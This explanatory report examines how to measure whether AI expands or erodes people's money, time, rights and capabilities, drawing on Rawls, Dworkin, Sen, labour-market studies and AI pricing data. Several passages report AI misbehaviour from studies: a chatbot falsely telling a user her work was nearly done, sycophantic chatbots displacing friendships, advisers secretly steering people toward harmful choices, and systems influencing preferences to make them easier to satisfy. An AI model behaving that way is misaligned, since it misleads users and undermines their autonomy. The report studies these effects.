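# Measuring whether AI expands or erodes people's general-purpose means to pursue their own aims

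## What is being measured, and why leave people's goals out of it

Artificial intelligence can add to or take from people's general-purpose means, the things that help a person pursue almost any aim, such as money, time, skills, health, rights and knowledge. To study this effect, researchers ask whether people can do more or less of whatever they may want to do, without assuming what that is, once an organisation has put an AI system into use. A tenant who has learnt how to contest an eviction and a shopkeeper who has obtained a line of credit have both gained something, and an observer can tell this without knowing what either will do with it.

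A goal-independent measure is one that an observer can compute without knowing what the particular person wants. It depends on a distinction between means and aims that is less clear in practice than in theory. People want health and friendship for their own sake as well as for what these make possible, and a measure of means counts only what they make possible. It should also count only what a person can use. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons, which does not give that person much power. A goal-independent measure still involves a value judgment, because anyone who cares about the result already thinks it is good that people can follow their own aims.

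Whether AI expands or erodes people's means can depend on the baseline used for comparison, such as a world without AI, an earlier year or a different AI policy.

### Four things that are easier to count

Organisations that deploy AI usually know how satisfied users are, how much work gets done, how people feel and how many of them use the product. Each of these measures can improve while people's means to pursue their own aims shrink.

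Satisfaction surveys can miss a real disadvantage, though they are the most tempting substitute because they seem to let people judge for themselves. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In two of four parallel runs, participants were randomly assigned an agent running on a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants rated the deals of both models as about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint), so a satisfaction survey would have missed the whole disadvantage. The participants were volunteers from a single office, and none of them lost the money, because the only run that led to real exchanges used the stronger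 model for everyone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with a marked potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline.

Asking people whether they feel more capable gets closer to the question but has the same weakness. Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). Most described feeling more able to shape their lives. One business owner had asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using AI and credited it with taking her from 60 per cent of her potential to more than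 80. She may be right, since she also said it had helped her leave a religious cult. But interviews cannot separate a real gain from a boost in confidence, and the researchers warn that the feeling may not bring material effects or lasting capacity.

Productivity can diverge from means in a different way, because people can do more and better work while deciding less of it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions, which may not count as productive work. The work did improve in a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent. The median analysis took 65 minutes, against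 90 without AI, and 6% of analyses had serious flaws, against 55%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. But on each of four judgement calls, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip, and the specialists went with the agent's option 86% of the time.

Wellbeing can be a misleading measure of people's means because comfort feels good whatever it replaces. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied 3,075 participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) and found that flattering chatbots immediately gave the kind of emotional support people associate with close friends and family. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to take personal problems to the chatbot as to those people, and were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Friends are, among much else,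 a general-purpose means, since they lend money, look after children and hear about jobs. The study recorded dissatisfaction, not lost friendships, though a South Korean user in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* described losing a friend after turning to Claude during a strained period. Wellbeing can also fall as someone's means grow, for example when a promotion brings her money and influence but makes her miserable.

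The remaining candidate, adoption, doesn't show whether people have kept or lost power. The forum post on disempowerment points out that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, it does not follow that they have lost power in any important sense. They may have handed over drudgery and kept the decisions. But high adoption could also mean that people have no choice about using AI, and forced adoption is one of the worries that Anthropic's interviewees raised about their autonomy.

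### Why not simply ask what people want?

The obvious alternative, measuring each person's progress towards their own aims, has several difficulties. The plainest is that people's aims vary. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and used software to sort each person's main wish for AI into one of nine categories. The largest category, doing one's job better, accounted for 18.8%. Free time accounted for 11.1%, financial independence for 9.7% and creative expression for 5.6%. A measure built around any one of these would have missed the main wish of at least four in five people, even though they all used the same product and had agreed to talk about it.

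About a third of the wishes people expressed in the interviews came down to wanting more means, namely time, money or mental bandwidth. Many people first talked about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would allow, they described a different aim. A worker in Colombia, for example, was glad to have cooked with her mother on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. An assistant that treated productivity as her aim would have filled that evening with more tasks.

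Aims also change, and people may not know what theirs are. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a paper on training AI assistants, gives both as reasons why an assistant struggles to infer a person's goals from behaviour, and adds a third: people often act badly by the standard of their own goals. The third reason has the deepest consequences. Let R be what a person wants, expressed as a score for every outcome, and let p be the way she turns wants into actions. An observer sees only her behaviour, p(R). Inferring R from that behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that many different versions of R typically fit the same behaviour.

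Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every score doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. But a person who pursues R perfectly behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite, −R, and gets everything backwards, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. An observer can rule out the second person only by making an assumption about p, such as that people are roughly competent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that some such assumption is unavoidable. In practice, the competing explanations are more ordinary. A resident who misses the deadline for a benefit may not want the money, may have forgotten, or may have found the form too hard. An assistant that guesses wrong will either keep reminding her about money she doesn't want or fail to help her get money she does want.

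Asking people about their goals, and combining what they say with what they do, helps with the forgotten deadline, but it helps less when the assistant itself influences the answer. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions and one of three AI advisers, two of which had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. In the emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a friend, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% and 41.5% of cases with those two advisers, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one, and at least three quarters of them still called the adviser helpful. As in the trial with the analysts, the AI influenced people's choices among a few options, which is a smaller effect than changing their aims.

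Even small influences on people's preferences are enough to create a bad incentive, though. If designers treat preferences as fixed and reward a system for satisfying them, the system can do well by making those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem and compares eight ways of defining a well-behaved AI for people whose preferences change. Each either left room for unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious. A goal-independent measure removes this particular incentive, because persuading a person to want only what is available may make her more satisfied but does not widen the range of things she could get.

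These difficulties led some AI researchers to choose a different objective. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's ability to control her surroundings instead of guessing her goal. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and explore whether an AI system with no beliefs about anyone's actual goals could be useful as well as safe. Their system still needs a general model of how a person would act if she had a given goal.

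### The worry about neutrality

Even when a measure leaves out an individual's aims, aims still enter the calculation, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as different and how much each is worth. Suppose one service can complete forty kinds of tax form, while another can handle a housing dispute, a school place and a medical appeal. The first service scores forty to the second's three if each form or case counts separately, but only one to three if they are grouped by the part of life they affect. Neither count refers to what any particular resident wants, yet each suits some residents better than others. General-purpose means also serve some aims better than others. Extra money, for example, is much more useful to someone who wants to travel than to a hermit.

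*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that increasing people's influence over future events also helps them, on average, to get what they want, provided that their possible wants are spread uniformly over all the states the world could be in. Real wants aren't spread that way, since nearly everyone cares whether they have a home and hardly anyone cares which of two identical chairs they sit on. Heitzig and Potham explicitly require that all goals be treated equally, so the score reflects how many goals a person can reach and how reliably, but not which ones. How many goals get counted then depends on what is on the list of goals and how finely the model of the world divides them up, and Heitzig and Potham warn that the people building such a system could settle on a "convenient" but inaccurate list and model.

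Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way, in which a designer gives more weight to likelier goals. The measure then fits real people better but again depends on guesses about what they want. Using no weights is also a problem, because strict neutrality between options provably reduces the measure to a count of them.

How much this matters depends on the comparison. If a new service keeps everything people could do before, makes none of it less reliable and adds something, any reasonable weighting will show no loss, unless having more options is itself a burden. When a service takes some options away and adds others, the weights decide the result. In those cases, an assessor who reports a single number without listing the outcomes behind it hides the most contestable part of the work.

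### Kinds of measure, and the bit

The proposed measures fall into five families. Resource measures count what a person holds, such as income, free hours, legal rights or access to an AI system. Capability measures describe what she could do or be with those holdings, given her health, skills and surroundings. Option-set measures gauge the number or variety of alternatives she could actually obtain by choosing them. Control measures track how far her actions determine what happens next. Goal-attainment measures estimate her chance of reaching each of many possible goals if she had it, and combine those chances into a single figure.

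Several of these measures are expressed in bits. A sure choice among k outcomes counts as log<sub>2</sub> k bits, so a traveller who can take a train to any of four towns has 2 bits. If she can also travel on any of four days, she has sixteen combinations, or 4 bits. The main advantage of the logarithm is that the bits from the two choices add, while the numbers of outcomes multiply. The drawback is that every doubling counts the same, so going from one outcome to two adds as much as going from fifty to a hundred.

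Now suppose a strike leaves each train with a 50% chance of running. The simplest correction weights each town by her attainment probability, the chance that she would get there if she tried. The four towns then add up to two, and log<sub>2</sub> 2 is 1 bit, the same as for a sure choice between two towns. Heitzig and Potham would score the four uncertain towns lower than the two certain ones, because they hold that concentrating the chances on fewer, more reliable goals increases a person's power.

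### The advice office

The following example is simple enough to score with a measure from each family. A town runs an advice office where a resident can reliably get any one of four things done. An AI service then replaces the office and offers eight things, including the original four.

The service has two possible versions. In version A, each request has a 50% chance of succeeding and otherwise yields nothing. In version B, every request succeeds, but the operator may withdraw the service after residents have forgotten how to manage without it.

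## Resources: money, time, rights and access to AI

Resource measures rest on a view that philosophers call resourcism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* defines it by its neutrality about what makes a life good. Its appeal for judging AI is partly practical, since governments already collect figures on prices, wages and working hours.

### Rawls's primary goods

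John Rawls gave the view its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Primary goods are things a rational person can be presumed to want whatever else she wants, because they are useful in almost any plan of life. His later list has five entries: basic rights and liberties; freedom of movement and free choice of occupation; the powers of offices and positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, the features of institutions that help people feel their lives are worth something. He called health and intelligence natural primary goods and left them off this list because society does not distribute them directly. He also left out free time. The economist Richard Musgrave objected that the scheme favoured people who choose leisure over earning, and Rawls replied that the list could include leisure, so that someone who declines to work counts as having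 an extra working day of it.

Rawls avoids most of the weighting problem by ranking the goods. Basic liberties come first, so an AI system that made everyone richer but made it unsafe to criticise the government would count as a loss, however large the gain in income. The remaining goods need weights only for the least advantaged group, whose position he uses to judge institutions. Those weights depend on which mix of goods a member of that group would rationally prefer, and Rawls concedes that answering this relies on intuition.

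Assessors who disagree about weights can still agree on some comparisons, as the economist Amartya Sen pointed out. Suppose one assessor values a free hour at $10 and another at $25. A change that costs a resident $80 a month and frees ten hours a month is a gain on both valuations. If it costs $150 a month, it is a loss on the first valuation and a gain on the second, and the index should show both results.

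### Dworkin's auction

Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) uses prices to weight different resources. In its example, castaways on an uninhabited island each receive the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer offers everything on the island for sale and adjusts the prices until every lot has one buyer and nothing is left over. The outcome passes what Dworkin calls the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers another person's bundle to her own. Anyone who did could have bought that bundle with her own shells.

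The envy test is not enough by itself. Dworkin imagines someone trading the island's entire stock of resources for plovers' eggs and old claret, then dividing these equally. Nobody prefers anyone else's share, but a castaway who dislikes both has a fair complaint. A company that gave every customer the same allowance of the same assistant would also pass the test, even if the assistant suited some customers badly.

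In this scheme, the value of what someone holds is its price, which reflects what other people would give up to have it. The bidders set the weights together, so no official has to pick them. An observer can therefore value a person's holdings without knowing that person's aims, but the result still depends on everyone else's. A castaway who loves the marsh that nobody else wants can live very well on her shells, while one who wants the popular beach cannot. Because people's talents differ, the castaways would become unequal once they started working. Dworkin's remedy is a tax and benefit system modelled on the insurance people would have bought against low earning power if they had not known their own chances. An AI system that destroys the market for someone's skill causes the sort of loss that such insurance would cover.

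Current prices are an awkward measure of people's resources when AI changes those prices. Suppose a resident is entitled to twenty hours of bookkeeping help a month, worth $1,000 at $50 an hour. If the price falls thirteenfold, the same entitlement is worth $77, although she can still do everything she could before. To avoid recording a loss, an assessor has to count the hours or value them at fixed prices.

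### Real freedom and a basic income

Philippe Van Parijs comes closest to a goal-independent measure in *Real Freedom for All* (1995), because he defines freedom by what a person might want to do, not only by what she wants now. In his view, a free society has secure rights, lets each person own herself, and gives the greatest possible opportunity to those who have least. He argues that such a society should first give extra help to people with serious disabilities, then pay everyone the highest unconditional income the economy can sustain. He prefers cash because payment in kind suits some aims better than others, and he rejects a work requirement because it favours people who like working.

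Rawls thought that people who surf all day off Malibu should support themselves. Van Parijs answered that surfers have a claim to an equal share of the wealth that nobody living earned, such as land and inheritances. More unusually, he counted jobs as part of that wealth. When more people want a job at the going wage than can get one, those who have it receive a rent, roughly the amount by which their pay exceeds what an equally able outsider would accept. He proposed taxing that rent to help fund a basic income. Critics reply that this lets people who choose leisure live off other people's work. That is the strongest objection to the policy, but it doesn't undermine the measure.

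One simple index is the income someone could count on without working, valued at market prices. A fall in hiring affects this index differently from a wage statistic. If employers stop hiring but keep paying existing staff the same, average pay stays steady while the gap between people with jobs and people without them grows.

### Aims that these goods serve badly

Rawls argued that people need not accept more money if they don't want it, and that nobody suffers from being offered a larger share. This works for a gift to a single hermit who has little use for money, but less well when everyone around her gets richer, because the cheap hut and the village that tolerated her may disappear as land prices rise.

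Thomas Nagel argued in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that primary goods are less useful to people who believe a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society than to people with individual projects. Someone who wants to sing in a village choir or live in a religious community needs neighbours who want to join in. An AI service could give her sheet music, lessons and ten free hours a week, raising every item on a list of resources. But she might lose the choir if the service also gave her neighbours a more entertaining way to spend their evenings.

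In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called goods "positional" if their value depends on having more or better ones than other people. If a hundred families bid for ten homes near a good school, doubling every family's income doesn't let any more of them live there. AI help with job applications is partly positional, since a better letter is worth most when rivals send worse ones. AI help with bargaining is too. In Anthropic's staff market, the stronger model's advantage came at the expense of the person on the other side of the deal. Adding up such advantages across a population will therefore overstate the gain.

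Money, time and rights remain useful for a very wide range of aims. But an increase in these resources is better evidence that a person's means have grown when only that person receives it than when everyone receives the same increase.

### The falling price of AI work

One argument that AI expands people's means is that it is getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye's (2026) *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

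Users' bills have fallen far less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices to estimates of each model's abilities and found that the price of a given level of ability fell about 40% a year per token, the unit of text by which providers charge, between January 2025 and July 2026. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. The prices of models that stayed on sale fell only about 7% a year, so customers had to keep switching models to get most of the benefit. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell, although the data on how many tokens a task takes came from a single date. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which accounts for what buyers chose, estimates that the average price they paid fell 17% a year.

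Test questions are also an imperfect substitute for real work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial that tested six models, including the strongest then on sale, on tasks from its own staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. A household that hopes to replace its accountant with AI may still have to pay someone to check the result.

### What people can earn

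The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had stayed on its 2005–19 path, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The missing jobs mostly reflect reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Because the shortfall is measured against the earlier trend, it includes the effect of everything that changed after 2019. The report's researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

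Comparing occupations gives more direct evidence about AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) sorts jobs in US payroll records by how much of the work a language model could help with. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, and base pay hardly changed.

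The researchers present these as descriptive facts, and the size of the gap is uncertain. The most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed, but only 9 points worse after the researchers adjusted for how many graduates each occupation employs. For 2022 to 2024, the gap is 13 points in the payroll sample but about 2 points in a large national survey.

Similar declines in young workers' relative employment long before chatbots are another reason for caution. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared young workers in exposed industries with older workers and with other industries. Young workers' relative employment fell by about 16% in the recent period, compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession. However, older workers in the exposed industries also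 lost ground after those recessions, and there is no clear sign that they have this time.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with similar firms that did not, measuring each against its own earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen about 11% relative to the non-adopters. The gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less, and wages showed no similar gap. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may decide to adopt AI and have a smaller workforce as part of the same plan.

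*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) goes furthest towards isolating a cause. It uses data from 41 countries to study foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI. This helps because a parent company's decision to adopt AI is less likely to depend on one affiliate's hiring plans. The junior share of the workforce fell compared with similar affiliates, but mainly because senior employment grew. The junior share can therefore fall without young people losing jobs.

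Two studies from businesses with a commercial interest in the subject had different results. The corporate-card company Ramp linked its spending records to workforce data for more than 21,000 US firms. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, reports that firms that invested heavily in AI increased their headcount by about 10% over two years, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Adopters were already growing faster, so the comparison is hard to trust as a measure of AI's effect. At the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found no effect on employment, but real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations exposed to AI, with the largest losses among low earners. They call this causal, but their method would also capture anything else that affected those occupations in the same years.

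The most consistent finding is that young people are having a harder time getting into office work, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. Even if pay within each job holds steady, people can lose income, because those who cannot get the job may take a worse one. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026) describes graduates settling for lower-paid work in shops and restaurants. They also miss the experience that would have qualified them for the next job.

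### One household's budget

Suppose a household takes home $4,000 a month and spends $400 of it on services that AI can supply, such as tutoring, tax help and translation. AI cuts the price of those services by 75%, but it also lowers the household's pay.

| Monthly amounts | Before | Pay down 5% | Pay down 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | $4,000 | $3,800 | $3,600 |
| Rent, food, transport and other costs | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
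| Services that AI can supply | $400 | $100 | $100 |
| Left over | $400 | $500 | $300 |

The household breaks even when its pay falls by 7.5%, the share of income it spends on these services (10%) multiplied by the price cut (75%). Even if the services became free, the saving could not make up for a pay cut of more than 10%. Most of the budget goes on rent, food and transport, which a cheaper chatbot does not directly affect.

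That calculation assumes the household wants the same amount of tutoring as before. If it keeps spending a tenth of its income on these services, it gets far more of them. The usual index for such a household multiplies the change in income by the change in how much of these services a dollar buys, raised to the power of their budget share. If pay falls 10%, the result is 0.9 × 4<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.03, a gain of 3%. The same household has lost about 3% when measured by the cost of its old purchases. Choosing between the two figures requires judging how much the household wants the extra tutoring, and a goal-independent measure was supposed to avoid that judgment.

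Time can also change the result. If pay fell 10% because a 40-hour week became 36 hours, the household would be $100 a month worse off on its old purchases but would have about 17 more free hours. The assessors who valued an hour at $10 and $25 would both call that a gain. If the 10% cut came from lower hourly pay instead, there would be no extra free time to offset the loss. In the milder case, where the household comes out $100 ahead, a 7% rise in its $1,500 rent would cancel the gain. Rent could rise that much if the household's neighbours were also ahead and bid for the same homes.

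The evidence on hiring suggests that losses may fall very unevenly. An average pay cut of 10% could mean that one household in ten loses its whole wage, and saving $300 on services does little for a household that has lost $4,000. A basic income would help more. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, who would still put full employment ahead of cash payments because "tighter job markets give workers options", including better offers and conditions. Paid work also gives people some leverage over firms and governments, which a cash payment of the same size might not replace.

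### Is access to AI a primary good?

Access to a capable AI assistant is useful in almost any plan of life, which is Rawls's test for a primary good. It needs to be listed separately from income only if money is not enough to get it. For example, if employers or courts came to expect AI-prepared documents, someone barred by a provider would lack something her income could not readily replace. Access would then begin to resemble a right.

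A subscription is also less secure than savings or a legal right, since the provider can change its price, limit its use or end it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* records two heavily used models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose promotional launch prices rose once adoption was established. Competition limits this power, as do models that people can download and run themselves. The best of those that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A model that far behind may be good enough for drafting a complaint to a landlord but not for negotiating against someone who uses a leading model.

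A resource index should separate AI help that a person could keep without the provider's consent, such as a model downloaded to a computer that can run it, from help that the provider can withdraw, such as a subscription.

In the town with the advice office, a plain count of services rises from four to eight under both versions of the AI replacement, whether requests always succeed or fail half the time. An index that includes rights can do slightly better with version B, if residents had a legal claim to the old office but have none to the new service. But it still describes only what residents hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) recounts Sen's objection that two people with equal resources can differ greatly in what they can do with them, as when one has a disability.

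## Capabilities: what people can do with what they have

Sen set out his objection to resource measures in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?* A wheelchair user has less left to spend than other people on the same income once she has paid for the wheelchair, and she still can't get into buildings that have only stairs. Illness, age, pregnancy, climate and discrimination also affect what people can do with the same resources, so equal resources are weak evidence of equal opportunity. Sen concluded that an assessor should measure what people can do and be, and treat resources as one of the causes.

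Dworkin defended resource measures by counting a healthy body as a resource and arguing that people who lack one should receive compensation. He would have set the payment by the same kind of imagined insurance that he proposed for low earning power. But anyone deciding how much cover to buy would have to consider what the disability would stop her from doing, which is the information Sen wanted to collect.

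### From resources to real freedom

A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, which is more than legal permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport.

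A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings she could achieve. Combinations matter because some options exclude each other. A single parent on low pay may be able to earn enough to feed her children, or to stay at home and look after them properly, but not both. An assessor who checked each option separately would overstate her freedom.

Conversion factors are the circumstances that determine how much a person can do with a given resource. The standard example is a bicycle, which gives its owner very little mobility if she never learnt to ride (a personal factor), if her neighbours don't tolerate women cycling (a social factor) or if the roads are impassable (an environmental factor).

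London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn these ideas into a formal model for judging AI systems. Let x stand for a person's resources, c for her own characteristics and s for the conditions of her society, including its roads and libraries. She chooses a way of using her resources, f, and the result is a bundle of functionings, b:

b = f(x; s, c)

Her capability set, Q, contains every b she could reach by choosing among the resources and uses open to her. At any moment she can choose x and f, but not c or s. Over time she may be able to change c and s too, for example by learning a language or moving to another town.

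An AI system can alter any part of this. It can be a resource, like a chatbot subscription, or it can make up for a personal limitation. *A matter of choice* (2025), a United Nations Development Programme report on AI, mentions live captions, spoken descriptions of images and sign language translation. AI can also change the social conditions people face, as when employers start using software to filter applications. London and Heidari therefore include people who never use the system, such as a job-seeker who doesn't know that a résumé filter rejected her.

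Conversion factors also affect how much people benefit from the same chatbot. UNDP cites a 65-country comparison in which ChatGPT's answers to questions about values were closest to those of people in the most developed countries and furthest from those of people in the least developed. Advice that assumes a kind of family or employer the user doesn't have may be less useful, even when it costs the same.

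### A resident who reads poorly and has no phone

One resident of the town with the advice office reads poorly and has no phone. At the old office she explained her problem to a clerk, who filled in the form, so she could get any of the four things done. The new AI service works by typed chat and sends a login code to the user's phone.

Several things now stand in her way. The missing phone is a lack of resources, while her difficulty with reading is a personal conversion factor. A town rule against logging in for a neighbour would be a social factor, and a long walk to the only public computer would be an environmental one. Assuming that a phone and a spoken service would together be enough for her, her options in version B, where every request succeeds, would be as follows.

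| What the town provides | Options for most residents | Options for her |
|---|---|---|
| The old advice office | 4 | 4 |
| AI service by typed chat | 8 | 0 |
| Typed chat, plus a free phone for her | 8 | 0 |
| Spoken service, but no phone for her | 8 | 0 |
| Spoken service and a free phone for her | 8 | 8 |

A town that tried the two remedies separately would conclude that neither works. It could also miss the problem by looking at averages. If 10% of residents are in her position, the typed service raises the average number of options from 4 to 7.2, even though those residents lose all their options.

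Half of all requests fail in version A, but the failures may not be spread evenly among residents. For example, 80 out of every 100 residents could succeed 60% of the time, while the other 20 succeed only 10% of the time because they find it harder to describe a problem or spot a wrong answer. Tests run by the company's own engineers would not reveal this difference.

### Which capabilities belong on the list

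No assessor can measure everything a person might do or be, so someone has to choose which capabilities to measure. Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who did most to develop the approach after Sen, offers a fixed list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that a life lacking even one of these falls short of human dignity, and that governments should guarantee everyone a minimum level of each.

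Nussbaum sets a minimum for each of ten central capabilities and does not allow trade-offs below these minimums. If a school's AI system taught children to read faster but watched them so closely that they were afraid to make friends, the gain in learning would not cancel the loss of affiliation. This rule prevents a good average from hiding the loss of something essential. It gives less guidance once everyone is above the minimums, or when a government can't afford to meet all ten.

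Sen uses particular lists for particular studies but refuses to endorse "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities". He thinks the people concerned should choose the list through public discussion and democratic procedures, since a philosopher who chooses it in advance leaves them no say. Nussbaum replies, in part, that her list is open to revision and abstract enough for each country to apply in its own way. Sen's position also has a practical weakness, because he never explained in detail how the discussion should work. For example, the resident who reads poorly could easily be missing from an online consultation about the service that excludes her.

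As with money and free time, people in such a discussion can agree on some comparisons without agreeing on exact weights. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people value a unit of literacy at anywhere from a fifth to a half of a unit of health. They would all prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one unit of health and two of literacy.

Ingrid Robeyns proposes standardising the method for choosing a list of capabilities instead of the list itself. In *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality* (2003), she asks researchers to state their list openly, explain how they arrived at it and match its level of detail to the purpose. She also asks them to write down everything that matters first, then a shorter list of what they have the data to measure, so that readers can see what was left out. Her own list for studying gender inequality in Western societies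 has fourteen entries, including unpaid care and control over one's own time, which income figures leave out.

For the advice office, Robeyns's first list might include keeping one's home, getting medical treatment, and dealing with the authorities without having to reveal private matters to a neighbour. The town's records might cover only the first two. Publishing both lists would at least let residents see that nobody had checked the third.

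### What people "have reason to value"

Sen defines capabilities as freedoms to achieve what people "have reason to value", which seems to bring their aims back into the measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three readings of this phrase. It could mean what a person has concluded is valuable, what she would value after proper reflection or public debate, or what is valuable whether or not she thinks so.

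On the first reading, measuring capability depends on a person's goals, because an assessor has to ask each person what she values. The second reading may allow a list that a community has agreed on, and the third allows a list that a philosopher has defended. An assessor can apply either list to a stranger without knowing what she wants. But neither list is neutral, because someone who cares about none of the items could score highly and still be unable to live as she wishes.

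Some philosophers avoid the phrase and define a capability as the freedom to do or be anything, good or bad. This definition helps researchers studying domestic violence, for instance, who need to know whether husbands can commit it with impunity. Under the same definition, an AI tool that lets someone make fake sexual images of a classmate would add to the user's capabilities. An assessor could then record the classmate's loss separately instead of excluding the case by definition.

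If every option counts, though, many trivial ones can outweigh a few important ones. A tenth brand of washing powder matters much less than a vote. Sen also points out that eradicating malaria from a region makes its inhabitants freer, even though it adds no options and removes the option of living with malaria. He therefore judges a capability set by the value of its options rather than their number.

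The approach is closest to being goal-independent when assessors describe functionings in general terms. They ask whether a person can read or travel, without asking what she wants to read or where she wants to go. This leaves the specific aim to her, but assessors must still judge whether reading and travel belong on the list.

### Wanting only what one can get

People often stop wanting what they cannot have. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, and Sen uses it to argue against judging people's lives by their satisfaction. One of his examples is a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India were a particularly deprived group. The widows had probably learnt not to expect good health or not to complain.

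A policy that aimed only at satisfaction would give less help to someone who stays cheerful through a serious disability than to a healthy person who is hard to please. Satisfaction could also be a poor measure of AI's effects. If a clinic replaces its doctors with a chatbot, patients may be dissatisfied at first and then stop expecting to see a doctor. Their satisfaction scores would recover even though they had regained nothing. An AI system might also change people's values more directly, by persuading them.

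Critics call this line of thought paternalistic because it allows an assessor to dismiss what people say about their own lives. A woman who says she is content may have thought about the alternatives and chosen well. Capability theorists can answer that they want to give her options and leave the choice to her. If patients have a real opportunity to see a doctor and still prefer the chatbot, nothing has gone wrong. Sen illustrates the difference by comparing someone who starves with someone who fasts, who is also hungry but could have eaten.

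That answer is convincing when assessors measure people's options, but less so when they enforce minimum levels of actual health or schooling, as governments often do. Nussbaum accepts that some paternalism may be unavoidable. Sen's test is also somewhat demanding because it counts only values that survive reasoned scrutiny, which might exclude the value someone places on smoking.

### Inferring options from what people do

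Researchers can seldom observe a capability set, because it consists mostly of things a person could have done but didn't. They usually measure achieved functionings instead and treat them as evidence of the options people had. This is reasonable for avoiding malaria or being able to read, since almost everyone who has the chance takes it. It is much less reliable for voting, marrying or using an AI service, because many people who could do these things don't want to.

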